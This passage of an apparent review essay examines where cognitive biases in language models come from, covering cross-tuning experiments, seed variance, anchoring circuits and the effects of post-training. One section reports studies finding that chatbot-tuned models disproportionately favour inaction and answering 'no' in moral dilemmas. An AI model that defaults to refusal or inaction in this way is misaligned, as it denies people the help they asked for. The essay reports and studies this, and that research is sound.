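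The contrast in the first two rows could come from either the base models or the instruction data. If the data caused it, OLMo should come to resemble the tuned T5 after training on Flan, but if the base model did, OLMo should keep its own pattern whichever data it was trained on.

Fully training models of this size is expensive, so Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a much smaller set of added values, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the models they tuned on their original data still gained at least 85 percent as much as they had from the developers' own tuning. They trained each of the four combinations of model and data three times and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. Thirty of the tests came from Malberg and colleagues, and the other two measured the certainty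 effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

### How much is chance?

The three runs of each combination differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting point of the added values. Changing the seed changed some biases a great deal. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, and the three copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias.

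Those are extreme cases, but across the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds still averages about 0.10 for that set of OLMo models and 0.13 for that set of T5 models, which is larger than many of the scores themselves. This is also a problem for surveys of finished models, because they test one version of each model, and the developer could have gotten noticeably different scores by running the same training again.

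Averaging over seeds removes some of the noise. The averaged profile correlated with that of the developers' own tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the original bias patterns were largely preserved. That seems too strong, because correlations of that size account for only about 24 and 35 percent of the variation between biases.

Chance is probably not the only reason for the mismatch. Google's tuned T5 scores 0.44 on framing and 0.50 on belief bias. The three retrained copies average 0.11 and 0.10, and all three score lower than the original on both. The full tuning apparently produced biases that the lighter tuning did not. This matters for the comparison of base models and data, because tuning that changes a model less will leave it more like its base.

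### Base model or instruction data?

To compare the two influences, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a bias profile. They grouped the profiles by base model, then regrouped them by instruction data, and measured how well each set of groups held together. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its own group, and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Then

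silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all the models. A score near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart. A score of 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other one, and a negative score means they are closer to the other one.

Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model scored higher than at least 95 percent of random regroupings. The base model therefore had a detectable influence, and a larger one than the instruction data.

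But 0.104 is much closer to 0 than to 1, so the separation is weak. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base model and 1.327 between models with different ones, a difference of about 12 percent. The separation could still be real, because random variation in 32 scores pushes all the models apart and hides part of any difference between the groups. When a clustering program sorted the models by more detailed profiles, with a separate score for each scenario, it put all but two with others from the same base, although it had no information about which base each model came from.

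With those detailed profiles, grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.066 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.034. This time both groupings beat chance, though some of that may be an artifact. Both keep the three seeds of each combination together, while most random groupings split them up, which gives both an advantage even if only the seeds resemble one another.

The averages for single biases show what the clustering leaves out:

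| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

(Hindsight bias is seeing past events as more predictable than they were.)

Models built on the same base model score similarly on the first three biases, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. Loss aversion depends more on the instruction data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than any of the six tuned on Flan. Different biases therefore seem to have different origins, even in this one experiment.

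The published averages can also be used to compare whole bias profiles more simply. Two combinations with the same base model correlate at about 0.41 on average, two with the same instruction data at 0.29, and two that share neither at 0.26. This order agrees with the clustering, but each figure is an average of only two correlations, and differences this small could be due to chance. Combinations that share neither still correlate more than half as strongly as those with the same base model.

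Itzhak and colleagues then checked their result on six models that others had made by fully tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, without LoRA, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations. With the detailed profiles, the silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This suggests that the main result does not depend on the lighter tuning. But the check is weak because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by base model would come out best one time in ten by chance.

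### What differs between two base models

A finding that the base model matters doesn't show that human text does, because T5 and OLMo differ in nearly everything that goes into pretraining, and any of those differences could have shaped the biases. T5 has 11 billion parameters and learned by filling in missing pieces of text, while OLMo has 7 billion and learned to predict the next word. T5 can read a whole prompt in both directions before it answers, but OLMo reads only from left to right. Their developers also used different collections of text and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the units a model processes.

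Llama 2 and Mistral are closer in size and design than the models in the first comparison, so those differences confound the second comparison less. But their developers have not published the training text, so outsiders cannot tell how it differed. Itzhak and colleagues note that one could pretrain copies of the same model on different texts and then tune them identically, but they did not try this because of the cost.

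Another difficulty is that only one of the six base scores in the table of opposite shifts, T5's 0.09 on the certainty effect, is statistically distinguishable from zero. The other biases in that table became visible only after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that the base models have latent biases, which instruction tuning brings out. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation, but they assumed the latent biases and did not measure them. Alternatively, the base models may have failed to follow the questions, in which case the details of the questions couldn't have swayed them.

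Even if the conclusion about pretraining is correct, it counts against the view that models share their biases uniformly. Both base models learned from large amounts of human text, yet after the same instruction tuning they leaned in opposite directions on belief bias. Pretraining would then make developers' models differ on some biases as well as agree on others. All four combinations averaged above 0.088, the study's cutoff for telling a score from zero, on only two of the 32 biases, framing and in-group bias.

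### Changing what a model learns from

No study appears to have taken the obvious next step of measuring anchoring or framing at many points during a single pretraining run, or of pretraining two large copies of a model on texts that differ only in how biased the writing is. Two studies come close, but each measures something slightly different.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang et al., 2026) compared the four versions of Olmo 3 7B that its developer released, one after pretraining and three after successive stages of post-training. It studied models' tendency to repeat one answer when many would be valid. For example, when asked 30 times for a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned version answered "monarch" every time.

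For each of 4,442 such questions, they asked directly 30 times and then put the same question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased on a question if one answer made up more than 65 percent of the direct replies. They called the bias deep if that answer also kept coming back in the everyday situations, and shallow if it did not. (Formally, the answer's share of the direct replies multiplied by its share of the others had to exceed 0.40.)

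The base model already had a deep bias, meaning a preference that holds up across situations, on 9.8 percent of the questions, and this share rose only to 12.6 percent by the end of post-training. The share with shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. The instruction-tuned model's favorite answer matched the base model's in 62 percent of cases where the bias was deepest and in 21 percent where it was shallowest. Deep biases therefore seem to come mostly from pretraining, which fits the idea of a latent bias.

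This may not carry over to cognitive biases. Naming the monarch reflects which butterfly people mention most, and it is hardly an error of judgment. The deep biases that Vo and colleagues found are also answers that stay the same, whereas in a framing effect the answer changes with the wording. They tested models only at the end of each training stage, so they can't tell when during pretraining the preferences formed.

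In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations and no human prose. The equations were of the kind needed to work out what a gamble or a delayed payment is worth. One version of the training data included all probabilities and amounts of money equally often. Another roughly matched how often they occur in daily life, so probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than middling ones, as in English phrases about probability, and small sums were more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts.

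The researchers then reduced the model's internal representation of each number to a single value and plotted it against the number. After training on realistic frequencies, the plots had the shapes that psychologists use to describe human choices. Mid-range probabilities were bunched together, and the curve for money was about 1.4 times as steep for losses as for gains, compared with the usual figure of about 2.25 for people. Training on evenly distributed numbers produced weaker distortions.

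This suggests that a model could acquire something like loss aversion from the frequencies of numbers alone. Human behavior still has an influence, because people's language and spending determined those frequencies, but the model would not be copying anyone's biased judgment.

This evidence is limited. The model never made a choice; instead, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression from its internal representations to people's decisions. In the largest set of risky choices, this explained 70.8 percent of the variation after training on realistic frequencies, 69.3 percent after training on even frequencies, and 21.0 percent with no training. The difference between realistic and even frequencies was therefore tiny on this measure. Because the regression learned from human answers, its success shows that the representations contain useful information, but not that the model would choose as people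 do. The same analysis of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, also found fewer human-like distortions than in the tiny model.

### Does reading in order cause anchoring?

Some biases could arise even without biased training text, because of how models process text. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues this for anchoring and for primacy, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes first. Most chatbots use causal masking, which means that when they process a word, they can draw on earlier words but not on later ones. A number at the start of a prompt can therefore affect the processing of much more text than a number at the end can.

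The amount that a model draws from each earlier word is called attention. Suppose that every word spreads its attention equally over itself and all the words before it. In a text of n words, the total attention that word j receives across L layers of the network is

Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

In a four-word text with one layer, the first word receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25.

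From this starting point, Wu and colleagues derive three theorems. One says that changing the order of a prompt must sometimes change the answer. Another says that removing this effect exactly, by averaging the answers over every possible order, takes n! runs for n items, which is already 3,628,800 runs for ten. The theorem on anchoring says that when an anchor comes before a question, the answer always carries some information about the anchor:

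I(answer; anchor | question) > 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If this made anchoring inevitable, models from every developer would have it regardless of what they had read.

The theorem is much weaker than its name suggests. Mutual information is above zero whenever the answer depends on the anchor at all, even if the answer moves away from the anchor or a probability changes only in the tenth decimal place. The paper's own definition of anchoring requires the answer to move toward the anchor, which the theorem does not prove. The theorem also does not establish the size of the effect, and models would have to agree on both direction and size to share the bias.

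The proof has problems too. It shows only that a model takes in some signal from the anchor, which later calculations can cancel or ignore. Wu and colleagues also estimate that in a typical model the answer carries at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) about the anchor. But in a standard experiment with one high and one low anchor, the answer can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because there are only two possibilities. The claim that earlier words always receive more attention in total holds if later words attend equally to everything before them, but a model that attends mostly to recent words need not favor the first ones.

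Their experiments are more persuasive than their theorems. They gave 12 models 20 estimation questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study and moved the anchor through eight positions in the text. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor came later, and a curve based on their theory accounted for 89 percent of the variation. In the six models with published rates, the anchoring rate ranged from 38 percent for Mistral Large to 51 percent for Llama 3 70B. This looks like a common tendency, although the questions date from 1995 and the models may have learned from discussions of them. The good fit also shows only that position matters, not that causal masking is the reason.

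They ran a similar test on 289 people, who anchored more strongly when the anchor came before some background information than when it came after. The theory had predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the paper reports 0.52. But the averages and standard deviations it gives for the two groups imply a difference of nearly 0.8. The theory therefore seems to have predicted the direction of the effect in people correctly but underestimated its size.

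T5 allows a better test of the theory because it does not process the prompt strictly in order. In the scores Itzhak and colleagues published, Google's tuned T5 has an anchoring score of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the tuned OLMo, which does process the prompt in order. Their retrained versions of T5 averaged 0.15 and 0.18, and their versions of OLMo averaged 0.04 and 0.08. These scores suggest that a model can anchor without processing the prompt strictly in order. They do not show that processing it in both directions increases anchoring, because T5 and OLMo differ in many other ways and the scores vary between seeds.

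Nearly all chatbots read text in order, so reading in order also cannot explain why the anchoring index for random numbers is close to 0 in some of them and close to 1 in others. A more modest and defensible claim is that reading in order makes a model sensitive to the order of a prompt, while training determines how much an irrelevant number changes its answer.

The account also doesn't explain most other biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, but on four of the other five biases, every model went in the opposite direction. Anchoring may well have a separate cause. If so, we could learn little about framing or loss aversion from evidence about the origin of anchoring.

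### Anchoring inside the network

The clearest evidence that anchoring is present before post-training comes from studies of models' probabilities rather than their written answers, since a base model's written answers may not be usable.

*Anchors in the Machine* tested six small base models, each from a different organization, the largest being Llama 2 7B. It used variations on Tversky and Kahneman's question about the United Nations, with anchors of 10 and 65. The higher anchor raised the models' expected answer by a median of about 7 points, or 0.13 of the gap between the anchors. In the original experiment, the higher anchor raised people's answers by 20 points, or 0.36 of the gap.

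*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* reports a larger test on the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of 100 questions came with nine possible answers and a sentence about the number on a slot machine. Compared with control prompts that replaced the number with a string of X's, low numbers lowered the expected answer and high numbers raised it. Both effects appeared on 93 of the questions for Qwen and 85 for Llama. Together, the two shifts covered about 25 percent of the range of answers for Qwen and 8 percent for Llama. Both models therefore anchored in the human direction before any instruction tuning, but Qwen anchored about three times as much as Llama.

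This supports a pretraining origin for anchoring more directly than cross-tuning does. It doesn't show whether the cause is human text or reading in order, because both are already present in a base model's training.

Other experiments trace the anchor's influence through the network. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and measure how much of the difference between the answers those values account for. Huang and colleagues did this with ten anchored questions on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The anchor words affected the answer only in the first half of the network's layers, and there they mattered no more than the words naming the question's subject.

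The Qwen and Llama study used a related method to rank the connections between a network's components by how much of the anchor's effect they carry. The important connections again began in early layers in Llama, but began in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Similar behavior in two families can therefore depend on different parts of the network, though the difference is hard to interpret with only two families.

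Each model processed low and high anchors through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5 percent of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5 percent for high anchors, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Connections identified with one kind of anchor also accounted for the effect of the other kind almost as well. This suggests that a model has one general tendency to move toward a number it has seen, rather than separate tendencies to guess high and low.

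The base and tuned versions of each model shared about 65 percent of their top connections, but the two sets were not fully interchangeable. With low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the anchor's effect. Connections chosen by their ranking in the tuned version recovered only 29 percent in the same base model. Instruction tuning seems to keep much of the structure from pretraining but change which parts of it matter most.

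None of this explains why pretraining would produce such a tendency. One clue is that anchors affect models less when the models are confident, as *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found in tests of base and tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. This would happen if a number in the prompt simply made similar numbers a little more likely. A small increase in probability changes the outcome when many answers are almost equally probable, but makes little difference when one is far more probable than the rest.

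A model could learn anchoring from human text even if the people who wrote it were not prone to anchoring. Numbers that appear close together in a text are often similar, as with the prices on a menu or the dates in a biography, so a model trained to predict text could learn to predict numbers similar to the ones before them. Researchers could test this explanation by pretraining two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with its numbers shuffled between documents, and comparing how strongly each one anchors.

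## Does post-training remove, amplify or reshape the biases?

When a developer has released both a base model and the assistant built from it, researchers can test for the effects of post-training by giving both the same test. In most of these comparisons, post-training strengthened the certainty effect and belief bias. It also seems to have introduced a preference for doing nothing in Llama. Its effects on anchoring are mixed. OpenAI's models stopped making one well-known group of errors around the time ChatGPT was released.

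### Stronger biases after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* compared base and tuned models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families on three biases. One was the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. Suppose a shopper can buy a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 or a $350 phone with a rating of 60. A third phone, at $400 with a rating of 50, is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality. Adding the third phone should make no difference, but it makes people more likely to buy the $350 one.

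The second test, for the certainty effect, offers a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. It then multiplies both chances by four, to 80 percent and 100 percent. The $4,000 option is worth more on average both times, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The third test, for belief bias, pairs arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, with arguments of the same form about invented words.

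For the first two biases, the score is the increase in how often the model chooses the option people tend to favor. For belief bias, it is how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when common sense agrees with logic than when the argument uses invented words.

| Bias | GPT-3, base | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
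| Decoy, cheap target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

(OpenAI made davinci-002 with instruction tuning and davinci-003 with human feedback as well.)

On the certainty effect and belief bias, the base models score close to zero, while the tuned ones show a clear human-like bias. T5's scores moved in the same direction, though the rise in its certainty effect was not statistically significant. The certainty effect rises sharply from davinci-002 to davinci-003, which suggests that human feedback can strengthen the bias beyond the effect of instruction tuning. However, OpenAI did not publish exactly how the two models differ, so the feedback may not be the only cause.

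The decoy results are less consistent. Tuning moved T5's score from −0.15 to 0.20 when the target was the cheaper product, but from 0.02 to −0.18 when the target was the more expensive one. The tuned T5 almost always chose the more expensive product without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it choose that product more often. When the decoy was more expensive still, the model sometimes chose the decoy itself, a mistake that the human bias does not predict.

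### A new bias, or a new ability to take the test?

As with OLMo and T5, the base models' low bias scores may only mean that they were not responding to the content of the questions. The base version of GPT-3 chose the last option in the decoy test almost every time, whatever the options were. Some of the apparent amplification could therefore come from tuned models responding to the content.

The researchers also had to score base and tuned models differently. Base models tended to respond to a question with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities these models gave the permitted answers, correcting for any general preference for one answer. For tuned models, they read the written reply. In a small check, applying the correction to tuned models gave similar results, so the scoring method is less likely to have produced the difference between the two.

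Another experiment first gave the models a few unrelated examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show them the format. With these examples, the base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned Mistral's score without them. At least in Mistral, then, pretraining had already produced the certainty effect, and the examples only had to show the model what kind of answer to give. This fits the idea that tuning brings out a latent bias. But the base models' other scores stayed low even with examples, so the unfamiliar format does not fully explain the low scores.

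### Doing nothing and saying no

Moral dilemmas provide a clearer case of a bias that comes from post-training. People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models show a stronger omission bias than people do.

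Their first study compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The 22 problems included whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people picked the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also picked it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant changing nothing.

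Cheung and colleagues found a second bias that people do not share, a tendency to answer "no". For example, one question describes someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping. A model biased only toward inaction will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while a model biased toward "no" will contradict itself by answering "no" to both. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

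To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training for chatbot use probably caused the biases.

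Centaur makes this comparison more convincing than one between a base model and a chatbot alone. If the base model had no bias only because it could not follow the questions, we might expect the biases to appear in any version trained to take such tests, but they did not appear in Centaur. This suggests that the biases depend on the goal of the later training rather than on whether it took place. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the other three models in the study had no public base versions to compare.

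Newer tests cover more models, though only after post-training. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The model must decide whether to tell the friend to do it in the first version, and whether to stop a friend who is about to do it in the second. A model that answers "no" to both does nothing each time, although the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second, while a model that answers "yes" to both acts each time.

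| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

Seven of the eight models lean toward inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action. In all three families with two sizes, the smaller model is more biased, so two models trained as chatbots by the same developer can differ greatly in how biased they are. The rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. These scenarios produced an average rate of about 30 percent, compared with 17 percent for a random sample of all their valid scenarios.

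Doing nothing always corresponds to "no" in this test, so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The roommate example avoids this problem.

The preference for the word "no" is not universal either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 (always drawn to "no") to +1 (always drawn to "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Most of that came from the word and some from the order of the options. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes". GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost neutral at −0.08, but it clearly preferred the affirmative verdict when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". If chatbot training causes these biases, it evidently does not always cause the same one.

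### Trick questions that ChatGPT stopped failing

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models…* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) is the best-known report of biases disappearing. The researchers gave a series of OpenAI's models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

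The smallest models often failed to give a sensible answer. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting but wrong answer, as people do. The ChatGPT versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

The study did not compare a base model with its own tuned version, and ChatGPT may have differed from the earlier models in other ways, so post-training may not have caused this change. Hagendorff and colleagues had found human-like biases in instruction-tuned models in 2022, so some post-training had left the errors in place. If post-training did remove them later, the cause was probably something more specific than training to follow instructions.

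Later tests also showed that biases in general had not disappeared. When *Instructed to Bias* gave GPT-4 and davinci-003 one example of the format, GPT-4's certainty score was lower, at 0.20 instead of 0.43, and its two belief scores fell slightly, to 0.15 and 0.41. But its decoy score for expensive targets was 0.38, compared with 0.00 for davinci-003. In 2025, *The Bias is in the Details* found some bias in each of 45 models. The decision model Jev, which answers trick questions perfectly, still gave longer prison sentences after a higher dice roll.

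One possible reason is that trick questions have correct answers, which a developer can reward in training. A shopper's choice between two phones has no correct answer of this kind, so such training doesn't directly teach a model to ignore decoys. This explanation would also fit Bini and colleagues' finding that newer models became more rational in their beliefs but more human-like in their preferences. Belief bias is harder to explain this way, because logic does determine the answer and the early tuned models still became more biased. They may have learned to recognize a plausible conclusion before they learned to check an argument.

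### How confidence can hide an anchor

The best comparison for anchoring comes from *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which gave the same slot-machine questions to the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning made Qwen clearly more prone to anchoring, with the total shift from low and high anchors rising from about 25 to 34 percent of the range of answers. In Llama, the total rose only from about 8 to 9 percent, and tuning mostly changed the balance between the two directions. The low anchor's pull grew from 3.5 to 6.3 percent, while the high anchor's fell from 4.2 to 2.3 percent.

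The effect of tuning is hard to separate from the effect of confidence. Owusu and Feldman found that a confident model can keep its answer despite an anchor even when that answer is wrong, and that a model with little confidence can move toward the anchor even when its answer was accurate.

The arithmetic of probabilities shows how this can happen. A model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the model's favorite and the anchor, the probability of the anchor depends on the favorite's lead:

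P(anchor) = 1 / (1 + e^lead)

Suppose the anchor cuts the favorite answer's lead by 1. If the two answers were tied, the anchor's probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. If the favorite led by 5, the anchor's probability rises only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. The scores shift by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the answer almost never changes. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a large lead protects a wrong answer as much as a right one.

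Post-training could therefore make a model look less anchored by making it more confident, even if the anchor's influence on the scores stayed the same. Other research suggests that post-training tends to raise confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) reports a gap in overconfidence between base and instruction-tuned models, which narrows when the model's answer is presented as if the user had written it. Vo and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned model names the same butterfly every time, which also suggests that its probabilities have become more concentrated.

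Greater confidence can make a model more anchored on close questions and less anchored on the others. Suppose that tuning multiplies all the scores by four, which also multiplies the anchor's effect on them. Where the anchor used to cut another answer's lead over it from 1 to 0, it now cuts that lead from 4 to 0, and the anchor's probability rises by 48 points instead of 23. Where it used to cut the lead from 3 to 2, it now cuts it from 12 to 8, and the anchor's probability hardly rises, instead of rising by 7 points.

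Something like this could have happened in the Qwen and Llama study, judging by its scores. The anchor cut the correct answer's lead over it by about three times as much in the tuned Qwen as in the base version, and by roughly five or six times as much in the tuned Llama. Yet the tuned Llama's expected answers moved only slightly more in total than the base version's. The study did not test whether larger scores explain this, and tuning also changed which connections in the network carried the anchor's effect.

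### More biased but less human-like

A much larger comparison found that tuned models behave less like people, even if tuning adds human biases. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict people's answers in hundreds of psychology experiments. The data contain about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, base models predicted the answers better than their post-trained versions at every size. The gap was largest for reasoning models, and it grew from one generation of Qwen to the next.

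The two results measure different things, and both can be true. A bias score depends on how far a model leans, while prediction depends on how closely its probabilities match the choices of a group that rarely agrees. Suppose that 72 percent of people choose a sure option and a model gives that option a probability of p. Its average prediction error, on the measure used in the study, is

error = −[0.72 × ln(p) + 0.28 × ln(1 − p)]

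A model that exaggerates a human bias can predict people's choices less accurately than a model with no bias. A model with p = 0.72 has an error of 0.59, and one with no preference (p = 0.50) has an error of 0.69. A model with p = 0.99 leans the same way as most people, but its error is 1.30 because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the choice made by the other 28 percent.

Exaggeration is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also checked how often each model's top answer matched the person's, which does not penalize overconfidence in this way, and the post-trained models still did worse. Their top answers must therefore differ from people's in some experiments, and the researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human quirks. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists earlier findings on both sides, including that instruction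 tuning introduced biases and that models trained on human feedback failed to reproduce the biases people show in surveys.

Training a model on people's preferences also has different effects from training it on their behavior. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that preference training does not by itself make a model's responses more human-like and can make them less so. Training directly on human responses brought the length and variety of the model's responses closer to those of people. Similarly, training on people's choices improved Centaur's predictions of human behavior, even in experiments it had not been trained on.

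### How raters could pass on a bias

Preference training could add a bias if the people who compare answers have that bias themselves. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain how. The developer first trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

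Here β measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. Developers usually give every comparison the same β, which treats raters' mistakes as random noise.

Suppose three in four raters prefer the wrong answer to the Linda problem because it seems to fit her description. With β = 1, the reward model fits these ratings best by scoring the wrong answer about 1.1 points (ln 3) higher than the right one. It can't distinguish a shared mistake from a real preference. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, so it may give the wrong answer more often than the raters chose it.

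To reduce bias, Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that another language model judges likely to reflect a bias, so that they count for less. They tried this on two collections of bias tests, one from Malberg and colleagues. In the training data, the biased answer was usually marked as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

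This experiment supports the claim that biased ratings can produce a biased model. It doesn't show that this happened to Llama, GPT or any other commercial family, because the researchers created the biased ratings instead of collecting them from raters. Showing that it happened in a particular family would require the developer's actual ratings, evidence that raters favored biased answers, and a comparison of the same model trained with and without those ratings.

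The closest evidence from real raters is about overconfidence, which *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces to post-training, specifically to raters' dislike of answers that express uncertainty. If that is right, raters can affect anchoring indirectly by rewarding confident answers, even if they never see an anchor.

The tendency to answer "no" is hard to explain as simply inherited from people, because people barely have it. Raters may still have caused it, for instance by favoring cautious replies when requests sounded risky. Maier, one of the researchers on the moral dilemmas, blames the effort to make the chatbot behave in ways the company and its users considered good. Testing either suggestion would require the data that Meta used to train Llama.

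### Why closed models are out of reach

All of these comparisons need a base model, and the developers of the most widely used assistants do not release theirs. *Instructed to Bias* could measure GPT-4's biases but could not determine which came from tuning, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's base version. The study of moral dilemmas had the same limitation with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

An older model from the same company is a poor substitute for the base model, because a new version may differ in size, design and pretraining text as well as post-training, any of which could change its biases. Asking the finished assistant to behave like a base model does not help either, since post-training has already changed its weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could compare their own models before and after post-training, but outsiders can study its effects directly only in open families such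 as Llama, Qwen and OLMo. Closed models may respond to post-training differently.

### Which biases moved, and in which direction

The comparisons, including the shifts in OLMo and T5 that motivated the cross-tuning experiment, add up as follows:

| Bias | Families compared | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | GPT-3, Mistral, T5, OLMo | Stronger in all four |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | GPT-3, Mistral, T5, OLMo | Stronger in three, reversed in OLMo |
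| Certainty effect | GPT-3, Mistral, T5, OLMo | Stronger in GPT-3 and Mistral, unclear in T5, reversed in OLMo |
| Decoy effect | GPT-3, Mistral, T5 | Mixed |
| Anchoring | Qwen, Llama | Stronger in Qwen, about the same in Llama |
| Omission bias and answering "no" | Llama | Appeared in the chatbot |
| Errors on trick questions | OpenAI's models, without matched base versions | Mostly gone in ChatGPT |

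Only belief bias on invalid arguments grew in all four families, even though their developers tuned them on different data. Different kinds of post-training may teach the same bias, or all four base models may have been too poor at the task to show a bias they already had. Repeating the test on base models that can already judge arguments about invented words would help decide between these explanations.

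## Does reasoning before answering remove the biases?

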